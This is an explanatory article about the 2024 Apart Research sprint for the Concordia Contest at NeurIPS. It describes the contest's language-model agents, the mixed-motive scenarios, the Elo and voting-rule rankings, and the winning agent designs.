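# The 2024 Apart Research sprint for the Concordia Contest

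## What was the sprint, and what came out of the weekend?

On the weekend of 6–8 September 2024, Apart Research and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a sprint, or hackathon, on building AI agents that cooperate. It was a warm-up for the Concordia Contest, a competition at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The contest is named after Concordia, an open-source Google DeepMind library for simulations in which agents talk and act in writing. People could enter the contest without attending the sprint. The public record of the sprint is little more than a paragraph in an announcement and a sentence in a later recap, whereas the contest has a long technical report that ranks every agent in the final evaluation.

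### The contest it prepared people for

A language-model agent is a program that leaves its decisions to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The program describes the situation to the model, asks what to say or do next, and turns the answer into an action. Contest entrants had to write such agents for mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When two merchants haggle over fruit, for example, both may lose if no sale takes place, but a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. The contest report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), places such situations between two older kinds of test, contests like chess and poker, where agents try to defeat each other, and team tasks, where they try to coordinate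 with partners.

The organisers wanted to measure what they call cooperative intelligence. *Concordia Contest 2024*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for entrants, defines this as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in varied environments and with varied partners. Smith and colleagues reach a similar definition by adapting one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They add a wide range of co-players, since a strategy that works among generous partners may fail among stubborn ones, and restrict the goals to mutual gains.

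The change of wording from "social welfare" to "mutual gains" avoids the need to compare one party's gain with another's and add them up, as scoring social welfare directly would require. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over whether that makes sense. Smith and colleagues instead try to choose situations in which an agent does well for itself if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain that come up. An agent's own score can then serve as a measure of its cooperativeness, but only to the extent that the situations have that property.

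Many of the same researchers had run a predecessor to the 2024 contest, the Melting Pot contest, at NeurIPS 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a challenge in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a method in which several programs act in a shared game and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. The games also had mixed motives, and the organisers tested the agents with partners they had not met and in situations their designers had not foreseen. The 2024 contest kept this test of generalisation but used a different kind of agent.

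The change matters because the earlier agents typically learned from scratch, while researchers watched to see whether anything like a norm or convention would emerge from the rewards. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about bargains, promises and grudges, so the question is whether an agent can use that with strangers. The abstract in NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* lists the skills the organisers had in mind: promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning. The organisers said the contest was timely because they expected people to increasingly use personalised language-model agents, which would have to deal with other people and with each other.

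### The two organisers

Esben Kran co-founded Apart Research in 2022 as a non-profit that brings people into AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. It is best known for its weekend research hackathons, which it also calls sprints. In a funding appeal from late 2024, Apart Research describes these as three-day events with senior mentors, speakers and judges. Participants run a pilot experiment during the weekend, whereas at an academic workshop they would present finished work. Entries are open-ended, and a jury of established researchers reviews them without considering the entrants' CVs. Apart then invites promising teams into a part-time fellowship of four to six months, where they usually aim to produce a peer-reviewed paper.

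The hackathons therefore screen potential recruits as well as produce research. In a fundraising post with figures from November 2025, Apart Research describes a funnel that many people enter and most leave early, which it considers an advantage. By then it had run 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants, who had submitted 485 research reports. In its late-2024 appeal, closer to the sprint, the totals were over 20 hackathons, 2,100 participants and 350 entries. Each hackathon cost between $2,000 and $12,000 to run, and partner organisations often paid part of it. All of this comes from fundraising documents, so the counts are more useful than the success stories around them.

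In March 2024 Apart also held a weekend hackathon with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR needed new test tasks, and the 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 specifications and 28 working implementations. Ten of the participants went on to Apart's fellowship.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, and it reports a $15 million philanthropic commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It organised the contest with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. Its March 2025 recap, *Concordia Contest*, gives the primary goal as building a community of researchers who work on cooperation among language models. A hackathon suits that goal well, because the organisation running it specialises in finding new people. The secondary goals are to produce good agents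 and a technical report on which designs cooperate better. The foundation also had a less immediate aim, and its policy piece, *Cooperative AI and Governance*, describes the contest as one of its first steps towards setting evaluation standards.

The two organisations had already run a hackathon together in 2023. Chandler Smith, who organised the contest as a research engineer at the Foundation and is the contest report's first author, had also taken part in an Apart hackathon. In its 2024 appeal, Apart Research quotes him crediting Apart with the "initial spark" for his move from engineering into AI safety.

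### The weekend and the contest calendar

*The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), has the most detailed description of the sprint. It was published on 3 September, three days before the sprint began. It titles the sprint "Advancing the Cooperative Intelligence of Language Model Agents", which is the contest's subtitle with one word added. In the web address of Apart's event page, the sprint is just "the Concordia contest". Because the names are so similar, it is easy to mistake a figure for one event for a figure for the other.

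CBMM describes a two-day hackathon, although the dates run from Friday to Sunday. It probably started on Friday evening, since Apart says elsewhere that its hackathons last 48 hours. Winning teams would share a $2,000 prize pool, a fifth of the $10,000 offered in the contest. The contest's top performers could also expect an invitation to co-author the technical report.

The sprint also offered teams practice in customising agents in Concordia before the contest began, and the announcement linked to a tutorial and demonstration. The link may have led to the notebook that Smith and colleagues mention, a document that runs code in a web browser and lets people design an agent with little or no programming. Entrants had reason to want the practice. Twenty of the teams that submitted final agents answered a survey after the contest, and the difficulties they reported included a steep learning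 curve, made worse by bugs in the tutorial.

CBMM is explicit that the sprint was a precursor and not a requirement. The contest proper began with a development phase, in which entrants could submit an agent once every 24 hours and get back an automatic score. An evaluation phase followed, on situations they had not seen. The sources give different dates for these phases:

| Stage | CBMM (3 September 2024) | Cooperative AI Foundation (contest page) | Smith and colleagues (2025) |
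|---|---|---|---|
| Development phase | 10 September – 31 October | 18 September – 31 October | 15 September – 15 November |
| Evaluation | 31 October – 20 November | From 1 November | From mid-November, with final submissions due on 19 November |
| Private notification | 20 November (winners) | 20 November (finalists) | No date |
| Public announcement | No date | At NeurIPS, 9–15 December | At NeurIPS, in December |

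The third column is the better guide to what happened, especially for the later closing date, because it is a retrospective account and the first two are plans. It may still contain errors, since Smith and colleagues at one point date the contest itself to 2025. The opening date remains uncertain by a few days. The end is more certain because the NeurIPS programme lists Smith, in *Winner Announcement*, for the morning of Sunday 15 December.

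The development phase was originally due to open two days after the weekend, but by either of the later dates it opened at least a week after. Sprint teams could not have tried their agents on the contest's public leaderboard during the weekend, because the development phase, which fed the leaderboard, had not begun. If Smith and colleagues' dates are right, teams then had two months to revise their agents. An agent started at the sprint might have had little of its original code left by November, especially since the organisers were still changing the Concordia code during the contest.

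### Entries, teams and the report on multi-agent risks

Searches found no sign-up or entry counts for the sprint, no list of its sites, speakers, judges or winners, and no description of any project from the weekend. Other Apart hackathons of the period give a rough idea of the format. In June 2024, Apart and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, held one online and at several physical sites at once. *Finding Deception in Language Models*, Apart's write-up, reports that it opened with a keynote by Apollo's chief executive and covers the top eight projects.

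A hackathon on safety start-ups drew 101 sign-ups and ended with 11 final entries, each a four-page report. Apart's account, *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, also explains that Apart chose the winners by putting the reviewers' scores into a statistical model that accounts for reviewer bias, so that an entry does not lose merely because it got a harsh reviewer.

Apart's running totals from late 2024 average roughly a hundred participants and seventeen entries per hackathon. The sprint may have been about that size, but it may equally have been smaller, since it asked people to learn a particular software library. Nothing on record confirms either. The larger published figure of 197 participants is for the contest, not the sprint.

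There is one recorded outcome of the sprint. Looking back on the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that its ideas for agents came from teams that had met either at the hackathon with Apart or in the contest's Slack group, so at least some people who met at the sprint went on to work together in the contest. The Foundation doesn't say which teams these were or how many there were. The contest report by Smith and colleagues lists two participants, Akash Kundu and Jord Nguyen, under Apart Research, but this doesn't show that they attended the sprint, since they could be affiliated with Apart through its fellowship or its staff.

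Apart Research also says, in its 2025 fundraising post, that the results of a hackathon it ran with the Foundation contributed to a high-profile report on multi-agent risks. The Foundation published that report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), in February 2025, five months after the sprint. The report describes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't, as when sellers fix prices.

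In an appendix, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* credits some of its case studies to a Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon that Apart and the Foundation organised in 2023, and thanks the participants. That was a different event from the 2024 sprint. Smith helped to organise both the report and the contest, as did Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton of the Foundation. Two of Apart's leaders, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Esben Kran, are among the report's authors.

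## What did entrants have to build, and how was it scored?

Contest entrants had to write an agent that acts as a player in Concordia, which works like a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons. In such a game, the players describe what their characters try to do, and a game master runs the rest of the world and decides what happens. In Concordia, the players are agents, and the game master is another program built around a language model. They communicate only in English text.

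### One turn of a simulation

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how a turn works. Suppose an agent is playing Alice, who sells apples. The game master sends the agent an observation that Bob has come to her stall and offered two coins an apple. The agent adds this to its long-term memory, a record of everything that has happened to Alice. The record soon grows too long to send to the language model in full, so the agent has to pick out the parts that matter now.

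It does this with components, pieces of code that each keep one short statement about Alice or her circumstances up to date. One component might search the memory for earlier dealings with Bob and have the model sum them up in a sentence, while another tracks Alice's plan for the day. Some components don't need a language model. For instance, a hunger component can count the calories a character has eaten.

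The agent then joins the statements into a single text, adds a question about what Alice will do next, and sends it all to the model. The answer is her action, perhaps "Alice asks for three coins". In symbols, leaving out the time steps, this is

a ~ p( · | f(z))

where z stands for the components' current statements, f for the function that turns them into a prompt, and p for the model's probabilities over possible answers. The sign ~ means that the action is a random draw from those probabilities, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. An agent does one thing at a time: *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), which describes a later design of the library, gives each agent exactly one component for acting and one action per step.

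So far Alice has only attempted something. The game master has its own memory and components, which describe the state of the world. It uses them to write an event statement, a sentence that records what actually happened. It also keeps exact values for quantities such as money, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call grounded variables. If Bob tries to pay three coins but has only two, the game master can reject the payment and tell him. Finally, it sends a new observation to each character who would have noticed the event. An agent may get no observations or several before it next acts.

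The agents' design draws on an idea from James March and Johan Olsen, who studied how people behave in organisations. They held that people generally act as if they had asked what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The organisers' notebook for designing agents has the file name "three_key_questions". An agent built on these questions imitates a person in a role, and Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that it does not choose actions by calculating which one brings the highest reward. An entrant who wanted an agent to try to raise its own score therefore had to write that goal into its components.

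### The part that entrants wrote

Entrants submitted only an agent's scaffolding, the code that handles memory and components and writes the prompts for a language model. Smith and colleagues sum up the agent in the formula π = LLM(f(o)), where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding, LLM is the language model and π is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in any situation. In the official evaluation every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters.

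The agents were more complicated than the formula suggests, because the scaffolding could query the model several times before the query that produced the action. It could also do arithmetic or rule out actions that broke some logical constraint. *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025), one entrant's public code, lists components that summarise the past 24 hours of observations and retrieve the ten most relevant memories. Others hold negotiating advice, such as how to build rapport or get past an impasse, and track how far each of the other characters can be trusted. One checks whether somebody might be an imposter. The agent then lists its options and picks the best one for its goals.

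The organisers insisted on one model because teams with more money could otherwise have used stronger ones, and nobody could have told whether a high score came from the scaffolding or the model. They also had to consider the cost of running the evaluation, and chose Gemma 2 because it performed better for its price than the Llama and Mistral models they compared it with. Entrants could still use other models while developing their agents, and some compared Gemma models of different sizes.

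The rules also capped the number of model calls per step and the length of prompts and answers, although Smith and colleagues don't give the figures. Without a cap, a team could have had its agent draft fifty replies and choose between them at every step, at the organisers' expense. Agents also could not use plug-ins or outside databases during the evaluation. These rules made the comparison between designs much fairer, but conditions still changed during the contest. In the survey afterwards, entrants complained that the evaluation model had changed partway through, making their earlier results a poor guide.

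Each team submitted a single agent that had to play every role. Each character had its own memories, personality and social position, which the entrants did not know when they wrote the code. The same agent might play a fruit merchant in one simulation and a village elder in the next.

### The five substrates

A substrate is the rules and setting of a situation, without the other agents in it. The contest had five substrates. In each, the characters can gain by cooperating, but something makes cooperation difficult.

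In Haggling, two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds. Buyer and seller can both profit from a sale, but each wants the better price. The substrate tests negotiation and the arithmetic needed to recognise a good offer.

Pub Coordination has a milder conflict. Friends choose which pub to visit, and each has preferences but also wants company. Some pubs close unexpectedly, so a character may have to pass on the news or act without it. A good agent sometimes has to persuade a friend or give up its own favourite.

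The contestants in Reality Show play a series of small games, with a round of talk before each decision. The games are classics of game theory:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.
- In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and if neither does, both get the worst result.
- In a Stag Hunt, hunting together pays best, but a player who turns up alone gets nothing, so the safe choice is to hunt something smaller by oneself.

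An agent has to work out from the payoffs what sort of game it is in. It also has to decide how far to trust promises made in the round of talk, and how to respond to a contestant who breaks them.

In State Formation, raiders threaten two villages, whose elders negotiate an alliance. Both villages are safer with a common defence, but each would like the other to contribute more to it. Each elder also needs the support of influential people in their own village, so they may be unable to carry out terms that please the other village. The scenario tests whether an agent can satisfy several parties at once and then keep its agreements.

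In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike or to work. If enough of them strike, the boss raises wages for everyone. A worker who stays at work earns that day's pay and still gets the raise if the strike succeeds. The boss can also cut wages, and one of the other characters is a labour organiser. An agent needs to persuade other workers and discourage them from leaving the strike to others.

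### Residents and visitors

A scenario combines a substrate, a particular set of background agents, and one of two modes. In resident mode, most agents are copies of the focal agent, the one being scored. In visitor mode, most are background agents and the focal agent is the newcomer.

The strike illustrates the difference. Suppose, using numbers that are not from the contest, that there are five workers and the boss gives in if at least three strike. In resident mode, three of them might be copies of the focal agent and the other two might be background agents who always go to work. The strike succeeds only if all three copies join it and keep striking while the other two collect their wages. This tests whether the agent can keep cooperating with its copies when a few others don't cooperate. If each copy leaves the strike to the others, the strike fails because of the agent's own behavior.

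In visitor mode, the focal agent is a worker alongside four background agents. If two of them are sure to strike and two are not, the focal agent has to notice that a strike is forming and that its own choice will decide the outcome. If none of the four will ever strike, it would lose a day's pay and gain nothing by striking alone. Visitor mode therefore tests whether an agent can recognize the habits of a group it did not shape and go along with them when that is worthwhile.

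In a third case, all four background workers strike no matter what. The boss then gives in with or without the newcomer, who earns most by going to work, so scoring an agent on its own pay would reward freeloading. The problem shrinks if the others respond, for instance by refusing to strike the next day. Smith and colleagues included such conditional cooperators among the types of background agent, but also naive altruists, who are easy to exploit.

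### Why an agent's own return could stand for cooperation

Freeloading matters because the contest scored agents on their individual returns. Smith and colleagues propose a general method in which the score depends on how many agents in the simulation play jointly cooperative strategies. For the contest, they relied instead on choosing situations where, they write, defecting could benefit an agent in the short run but typically lowered both its own return and everyone's welfare. A reward model based on a language model converted the game master's outcomes into numbers.

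*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own. This gives some reason to think that individual reward is compatible with behaving well among strangers. But the finding is about which reward to train agents on, and it doesn't establish that an agent's own return measures how cooperative it is. Whether it does still depends on the scenario.

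The organisers also deliberately broke the rule in some evaluation scenarios, where the background agents offered no real opportunity to cooperate. A good score in these scenarios meant that an agent had avoided being exploited, which is a useful skill for a cooperator but one that a selfish agent might also have.

### Why the scenarios were held out

An agent may do well in a scenario only because its designer studied that scenario and built in a solution. The organisers therefore published one set of scenarios for development and held back a separate set of 14 for the evaluation. Entrants did not know which scenarios their agents would be placed in, or with whom. The organisers called this a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it.

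Entrants did know the five substrates, however, because both phases used the same ones. The organisers changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background agents, and in the last round the leading agents also played with one another. An entrant could prepare an agent for haggling in general, but not for a particular market or its merchants. CBMM had advertised a test of generalisation to "new social situations", which is accurate if it means new variations on the same substrates and new agents to interact with. The contest did not test whether an agent could handle a kind of problem its designer had never seen.

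### A Haggling example with numbers

Smith and colleagues do not publish the payoff rule for Haggling, so the figures here are illustrative. A seller has paid 2 coins for a crate of fruit, and a buyer can resell it at home for 5. The seller gains the price minus 2, and the buyer gains 5 minus the price. If they don't agree on a price, neither gains anything.

Scores in coins are hard to compare with scores from a strike or a night at the pub, so Smith and colleagues rescaled every score to lie between 0 and 1:

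rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in the scenario. Suppose the rules allow prices from 1 to 5 coins and each side has its own minimum and maximum. The seller's gain can then range from −1 to 3, and the buyer's from 0 to 4.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's rescaled score | Buyer's rescaled score |
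|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 3 coins | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sale at 4 coins | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Either sale creates a total gain of 3 coins and leaves both sides better off than no deal, so to that extent an agent's own return rewards cooperation. But a seller who holds out for 4 coins scores higher than one who settles for 3, although the pair gains the same amount either way. That difference in score reflects hard bargaining. If copies of one agent play both sides and their scores are averaged, the difference cancels out, and only whether a sale happens affects the average.

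A seller who makes no deal gets a rescaled score of 0.25, because she could have done worse by selling at a loss. She reaches 1 only if she sells for 5 coins, which leaves the buyer with no gain. In any sale in this example, the two rescaled scores add up to 1, so a pair of perfect cooperators would average 0.5, and a score well short of 1 does not always mean that cooperation failed.

In one dialogue from the contest, an agent playing a merchant called Maeve appears to sell at a loss. She says of some bruised apples that she "paid two coins a piece for them", but offers them for one and a half, and then for one and a quarter. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the exchange, and the summary praised her adaptability and the "pragmatic agreement" she reached. If the apples did cost her two coins each in the simulation, and the agent didn't make up that figure to haggle,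 she would have scored better by keeping them.

### What sprint participants worked with

The sprint let teams practise customising agents, which amounts to writing f. There is no record of what they used beyond the tutorial and demonstration. They may have run their agents on Gemma 2 9B, tried some of the five substrates, worked under the limits on model calls or used the two modes, but no source confirms any of this.

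The contest was decided on slightly different code from the code they had learned on. Smith and colleagues give the contest's version of Concordia as 1.8.9. The release notes, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, date that version to 25 November 2024, eleven weeks after the sprint and six days after the deadline for final submissions. The release updated the scripts for the evaluation phase, improved several baseline agents and added another time and place for Reality Show.

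## Who won the contest, and how did sprint teams fare?

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University who entered alone, won the contest with an agent called taehun_cgcal. The sprint teams' results are unknown, because no public source links a sprint team to any of the 25 agents submitted for the final evaluation.

### From 197 participants to 25 agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation counts 197 individual participants, 878 submission attempts (an average of four or five per participant) and 25 teams that submitted a final agent. Under the rules, each person could join only one team, so the teams would have averaged almost eight members if everybody had stayed to the end. None of the five teams that the Foundation honoured had more than three, which suggests that many participants dropped out.

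Running the simulations cost money. The organisers offered $50,000 in computing credits to people from under-resourced and underrepresented groups, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for entrants, *Cooperative AI Contest*. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, which Google DeepMind co-sponsored. Still, 14 of the 20 teams that answered the survey after the contest felt that a lack of computing power had held them back, for instance in testing their agents.

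### How the two stages worked

In the first stage, the organisers ran all 25 submissions and their own baseline, the rational agent, on the held-out scenarios. Each submission played with background agents that the organisers had written, not with other submissions, and the organisers then compared the results.

Smith and colleagues compared the agents using Elo, a chess rating system, because the settings of each substrate varied at random, which made raw scores hard to compare. Elo uses only the results of pairwise contests, and here a "win" presumably means a higher score than the other agent's in the same scenario. Elsewhere they describe the final ranking as an average of returns across scenarios, as the organisers had advertised. The difference probably mattered little in the first stage, since they found that the Elo order closely followed the order of average scores.

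The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how the agents will do against each other. On the usual chess scale, the formula for agent A against agent B is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so the expected score is roughly the share of comparisons that A should win. In2AI Megamind, which led the first stage, had a rating of 1588, and the rational agent had 1477. Megamind's 111-point lead makes the power of ten 10^(−111/400), or about 0.53, so its expected score is 1/1.53, or about 65%.

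Megamind, the best of the 25 submissions, had only a modest lead over the rational agent that the organisers supplied. The rational agent would still come out ahead about one time in three, though it finished sixteenth of 26, behind 15 of the submissions. Even against the last-placed agent, rated 1412, Megamind's expected score was only about 73%.

In the second stage, cross-play, the leading agents replaced the organisers' background agents and interacted with one another. Smith and colleagues write in some places that the top six agents advanced and in others that the top five did. Their results show five submissions and the rational agent. The sixth-placed submission, larg_best_option_agent, did not advance. Its rating of 1558 was four points below that of the last agent to qualify, which corresponds to an expected score of 49% against that agent's 51%.

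### The winners and the reversal

According to Smith's programme entry, *Competition Overview and Invited Team Talks*, teams at NeurIPS had 45 minutes to present their designs in short talks before the organisers announced the winners.

The top three entrants all competed alone. Cha took first place with an agent that looks for common ground with the others while considering its own expected profit. Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, who had no institutional affiliation, came second with fluffyagent_v16. Hyeonggeun Yun of Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer came third with an agent built around loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

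Honourable mentions also went to super_agent, by Sneheel Sarangi and Chetan Talele, and to In2AI Megamind, by Aliaksei Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev and Ilya Makarov. The table gives each finalist's rating, with its place in brackets. The last column is based on the pooled results of both stages for these six agents.

| Agent | First stage | Cross-play | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal (Cha) | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1546 (1st) |
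| fluffyagent_v16 (Kulandaivel) | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 1526 (2nd) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 (Yun) | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 1524 (3rd) |
| super_agent (Sarangi and Talele) | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 1486 (4th) |
| rational_agent (organisers' baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 1443 (6th) |
| In2AI Megamind (Korshuk, Buyantuev and Makarov) | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 1475 (5th) |

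Megamind led the first stage and then came last in cross-play, behind the baseline. Cha's agent rose from fourth to first. Megamind's expected score against Cha's agent was 53% based on the first-stage ratings and 32% based on the cross-play ratings.

Cha's rating fell from 1564 in the first stage to 1561 in cross-play, even though his agent climbed three places. Ratings can be compared only within a stage, because they average 1500 in each stage and the stages had different fields. The first-stage average covers all 26 agents, while the cross-play average covers six, five of which had been the top five in the first stage.

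The partners changed between the stages, which may explain the reversal. An agent can do well with characters the organisers wrote, some stubborn and some naively generous, and still do badly with other entrants' strongest agents. Chance may also have played a part. The top five submissions were within 26 points of one another in the first stage, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo rankings are sensitive to noise when differences are small. The 128-point gap between Cha's agent and Megamind in cross-play is much less likely to be noise, but Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for either stage, so one can't say how much less likely.

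### Other ways of counting

Elo is one of several ways to combine pairwise results into a single ranking. Smith and colleagues recalculated the rankings with three rules from voting theory, treating the agents as candidates and the simulation results as ballots. They also tried a fourth, experimental method on the first stage.

- Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every rival that it beats on a majority of ballots, and half a point for a tie.
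- Ranked Pairs accepts the majority results one by one, starting with the clearest, and skips any that would create a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- Iterative Maximal Lotteries looks for a random mixture of agents that no single agent would beat on average. It ranks the agents in that mixture first, removes them and repeats the search among the rest.
- Evaluation without Aggregation applies the lottery rule to each run of the simulations as a separate election, without first averaging the runs.

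The five finalists come out in quite different first-stage places under these rules:

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Maximal Lotteries | Without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI Megamind | 1 | 1 | joint 1 | 1 | joint 2 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | joint 1 | 2 | joint 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | joint 2 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Yun's agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | joint 4 |

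Megamind's first-stage lead depends little on the rule used to rank the agents. Under Copeland's method it scored 25 out of 25, meaning it beat every other agent on a majority of ballots. The place of Cha's agent depends far more on the rule, and the first stage decided who could play in the second. If the organisers had chosen five finalists by Ranked Pairs or by Evaluation without Aggregation, Cha's agent would not have reached the round that it won. Copeland's method would have left out super_agent, and Maximal Lotteries would have left out Yun's agent. In either case, xaurish_v2v_agent, which was seventh by Elo, would have gone through.

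In Smith and colleagues' evaluation tables, Cha's agent ranked fourth by Elo, fourth by Maximal Lotteries and joint second by Copeland's method. They nevertheless write that it was "never ranked among the top-five submissions", in the same sentence that gives its Elo rank as fourth. The agent also needed a top-five place to qualify for cross-play. It was outside the top five only under Ranked Pairs and Evaluation without Aggregation.

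In cross-play, Elo and all three voting rules put Cha first, Kulandaivel second and Yun third, so the choice of rule did not affect the prizes. The six agents had Copeland scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which means that each agent beat every agent ranked below it and there were no cycles for the rules to resolve differently. Cha's victory in cross-play is therefore much more secure than his agent's place in the first stage.

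Megamind's last place by Elo is less certain. All three voting rules put it fourth in cross-play, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. The rankings can differ because Elo takes the size of a majority into account, while Copeland's method, for example, ignores it. An agent that narrowly beats two rivals and loses heavily to the other three can therefore be fourth by majorities and last by Elo. Megamind lost its lead when the partners changed, but it was not clearly worse than the baseline.

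### Tracing the sprint teams

The Cooperative AI Foundation said that ideas for agents came from teams that had met at the sprint or on Slack. That can hardly be true of the top three entries, because each was the work of one person. Cha, Kulandaivel or Yun may still have attended the sprint and learned something there, but there is no record that any of them did.

The honourable mentions went to teams. The Foundation lists Sarangi and Talele as independent, so they might have met at the sprint, but they might just as easily have met on Slack or known each other for years. The participant list published by Smith and colleagues gives ITMO University as an affiliation for both Buyantuev and Makarov of Megamind, so they may well have known each other through the university.

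The people behind the lower-ranked agents are hard to identify. Smith and colleagues list about seventy contest participants who made notable contributions, roughly a third of the total, but do not say who built which agent. No list of sprint entrants has been found to compare with theirs. Guessing teams from the agents' names would be unwise, even though some seem to contain initials. A few entrants said in the survey that they had deliberately obscured their designs, often by disguising the agent's name, to make them harder to copy.

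Akash Kundu and Jord Nguyen, the two participants listed under Apart Research, may not have gained that affiliation through the sprint, since both were involved with Apart well before September. Kundu was already an Apart fellow in the spring of 2024, and in late May he and Nguyen worked together at a different Apart hackathon. Their project, a test for manipulative "dark patterns" in language models, came fourth. Neither the list nor the Foundation's recap links them to a particular agent.

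The affiliations on this list are weak evidence of whether someone came to the contest through the sprint. Smith and colleagues took them partly from participants' survey responses, and they list Cha as independent although the Foundation places him at Korea University. Someone who came through the sprint could be listed under a university, a company or no institution.

The list also includes groups of colleagues, such as six people from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute and six from the Communication University of China. These groups probably did not need a hackathon or a Slack channel to find each other, so the Foundation's remark likely applies to only some of the teams.

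No public record links any of the 25 placings to the sprint. Sprint teams may still have done well, since a sprint participant could have worked on any of the agents, including the winner. The two organisers could settle the question by comparing the sprint's sign-up list with the contest's team registrations, but they have not published either.

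## Which agent designs worked, and how far can the results be trusted?

Most of the leading agents tried to work out what the other characters wanted and weighed their own prospects, but many lower-placed agents did the same. Only five of the 25 submissions were clearly better than the organisers' rational agent. Every submission ran on the same small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

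### How the leading agents chose their actions

Most public information about the designs comes from short descriptions that Smith and colleagues collected from entrants. The earlier haggling example, in which the seller paid 2 coins and the buyer can resell for 5, helps show how some of the designs would work. Suppose the buyer has just offered 3.

Cha's winning agent considers common ground and its own expected profit when it acts, according to a note from his lab, *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*. In the example, the common ground is that both sides want a sale at some price between 2 and 5 coins. The agent would then compare what it expects to earn by accepting 3 coins with what it expects from asking for 4, which pays more but may drive the buyer away. Neither the note nor Cha's own description explains how the agent decides when the two considerations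 conflict.

Kulandaivel's fluffyagent first builds a structured picture of the situation and the other characters from its few observations. It then prompts the language model to act as a "trusted advisor" and reason about that picture using game theory and the idea that people decide with limited time and information. Finally, a custom component combines all this and selects an action.

Yun's agent uses a simpler rule. It scores each possible action's loss from 0 to 10 and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. To use invented scores, it might give holding out for 4 coins a 6, because the sale could fall through, and accepting 3 coins a 2, so it would accept. According to its description, the agent is also cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. Such an agent prefers a sure gain of one coin to an even chance of two or nothing, but would risk an even chance of losing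 two coins to avoid a sure loss of one. Minimising a score doesn't produce this pattern by itself, so the pattern must come from how the model assigns the scores.

Sarangi and Talele designed super_agent to imitate a rational human thinker. It considers each other character's personality and state of mind, then decides what to say and do under a fixed aversion to risk, adapted to the scenario. Faced with a possible strike, for instance, it might estimate how many colleagues will join before it gives up a day's pay.

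The Megamind team observed that no single strategy suits every interaction, so they gave their agent several "expert" personalities. The agent looks at what has happened so far, picks the personality best suited to countering its opponents, and considers both the immediate reward and the longer term when it acts. A set of experts can handle the organisers' recognisable types of character more easily than it can handle other entrants' best agents. This may be why Megamind fell back in cross-play, though nobody has tested this explanation.

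### Similar ideas further down the ranking

Secret AIgent, which came 20th of 26, tried to detect its own clones so that it could cooperate with them. The idea suits the contest's rules well. It matters most in resident mode, where an agent that recognises its copies can expect them to choose as it does. If three copies can win a strike together, each has a good reason to join. But every agent ran on Gemma 2, so a stranger may have sounded much like a copy, and an agent that trusts the wrong character loses money. The team also used evolutionary search to find good personality traits, and this search could easily have tuned the agent to the published scenarios.

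Sherlock, which came 23rd, also looked for other copies of itself and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. J7_se7en, which came last, had the model answer layers of questions about its emotions, social standing, group dynamics and risks before it acted.

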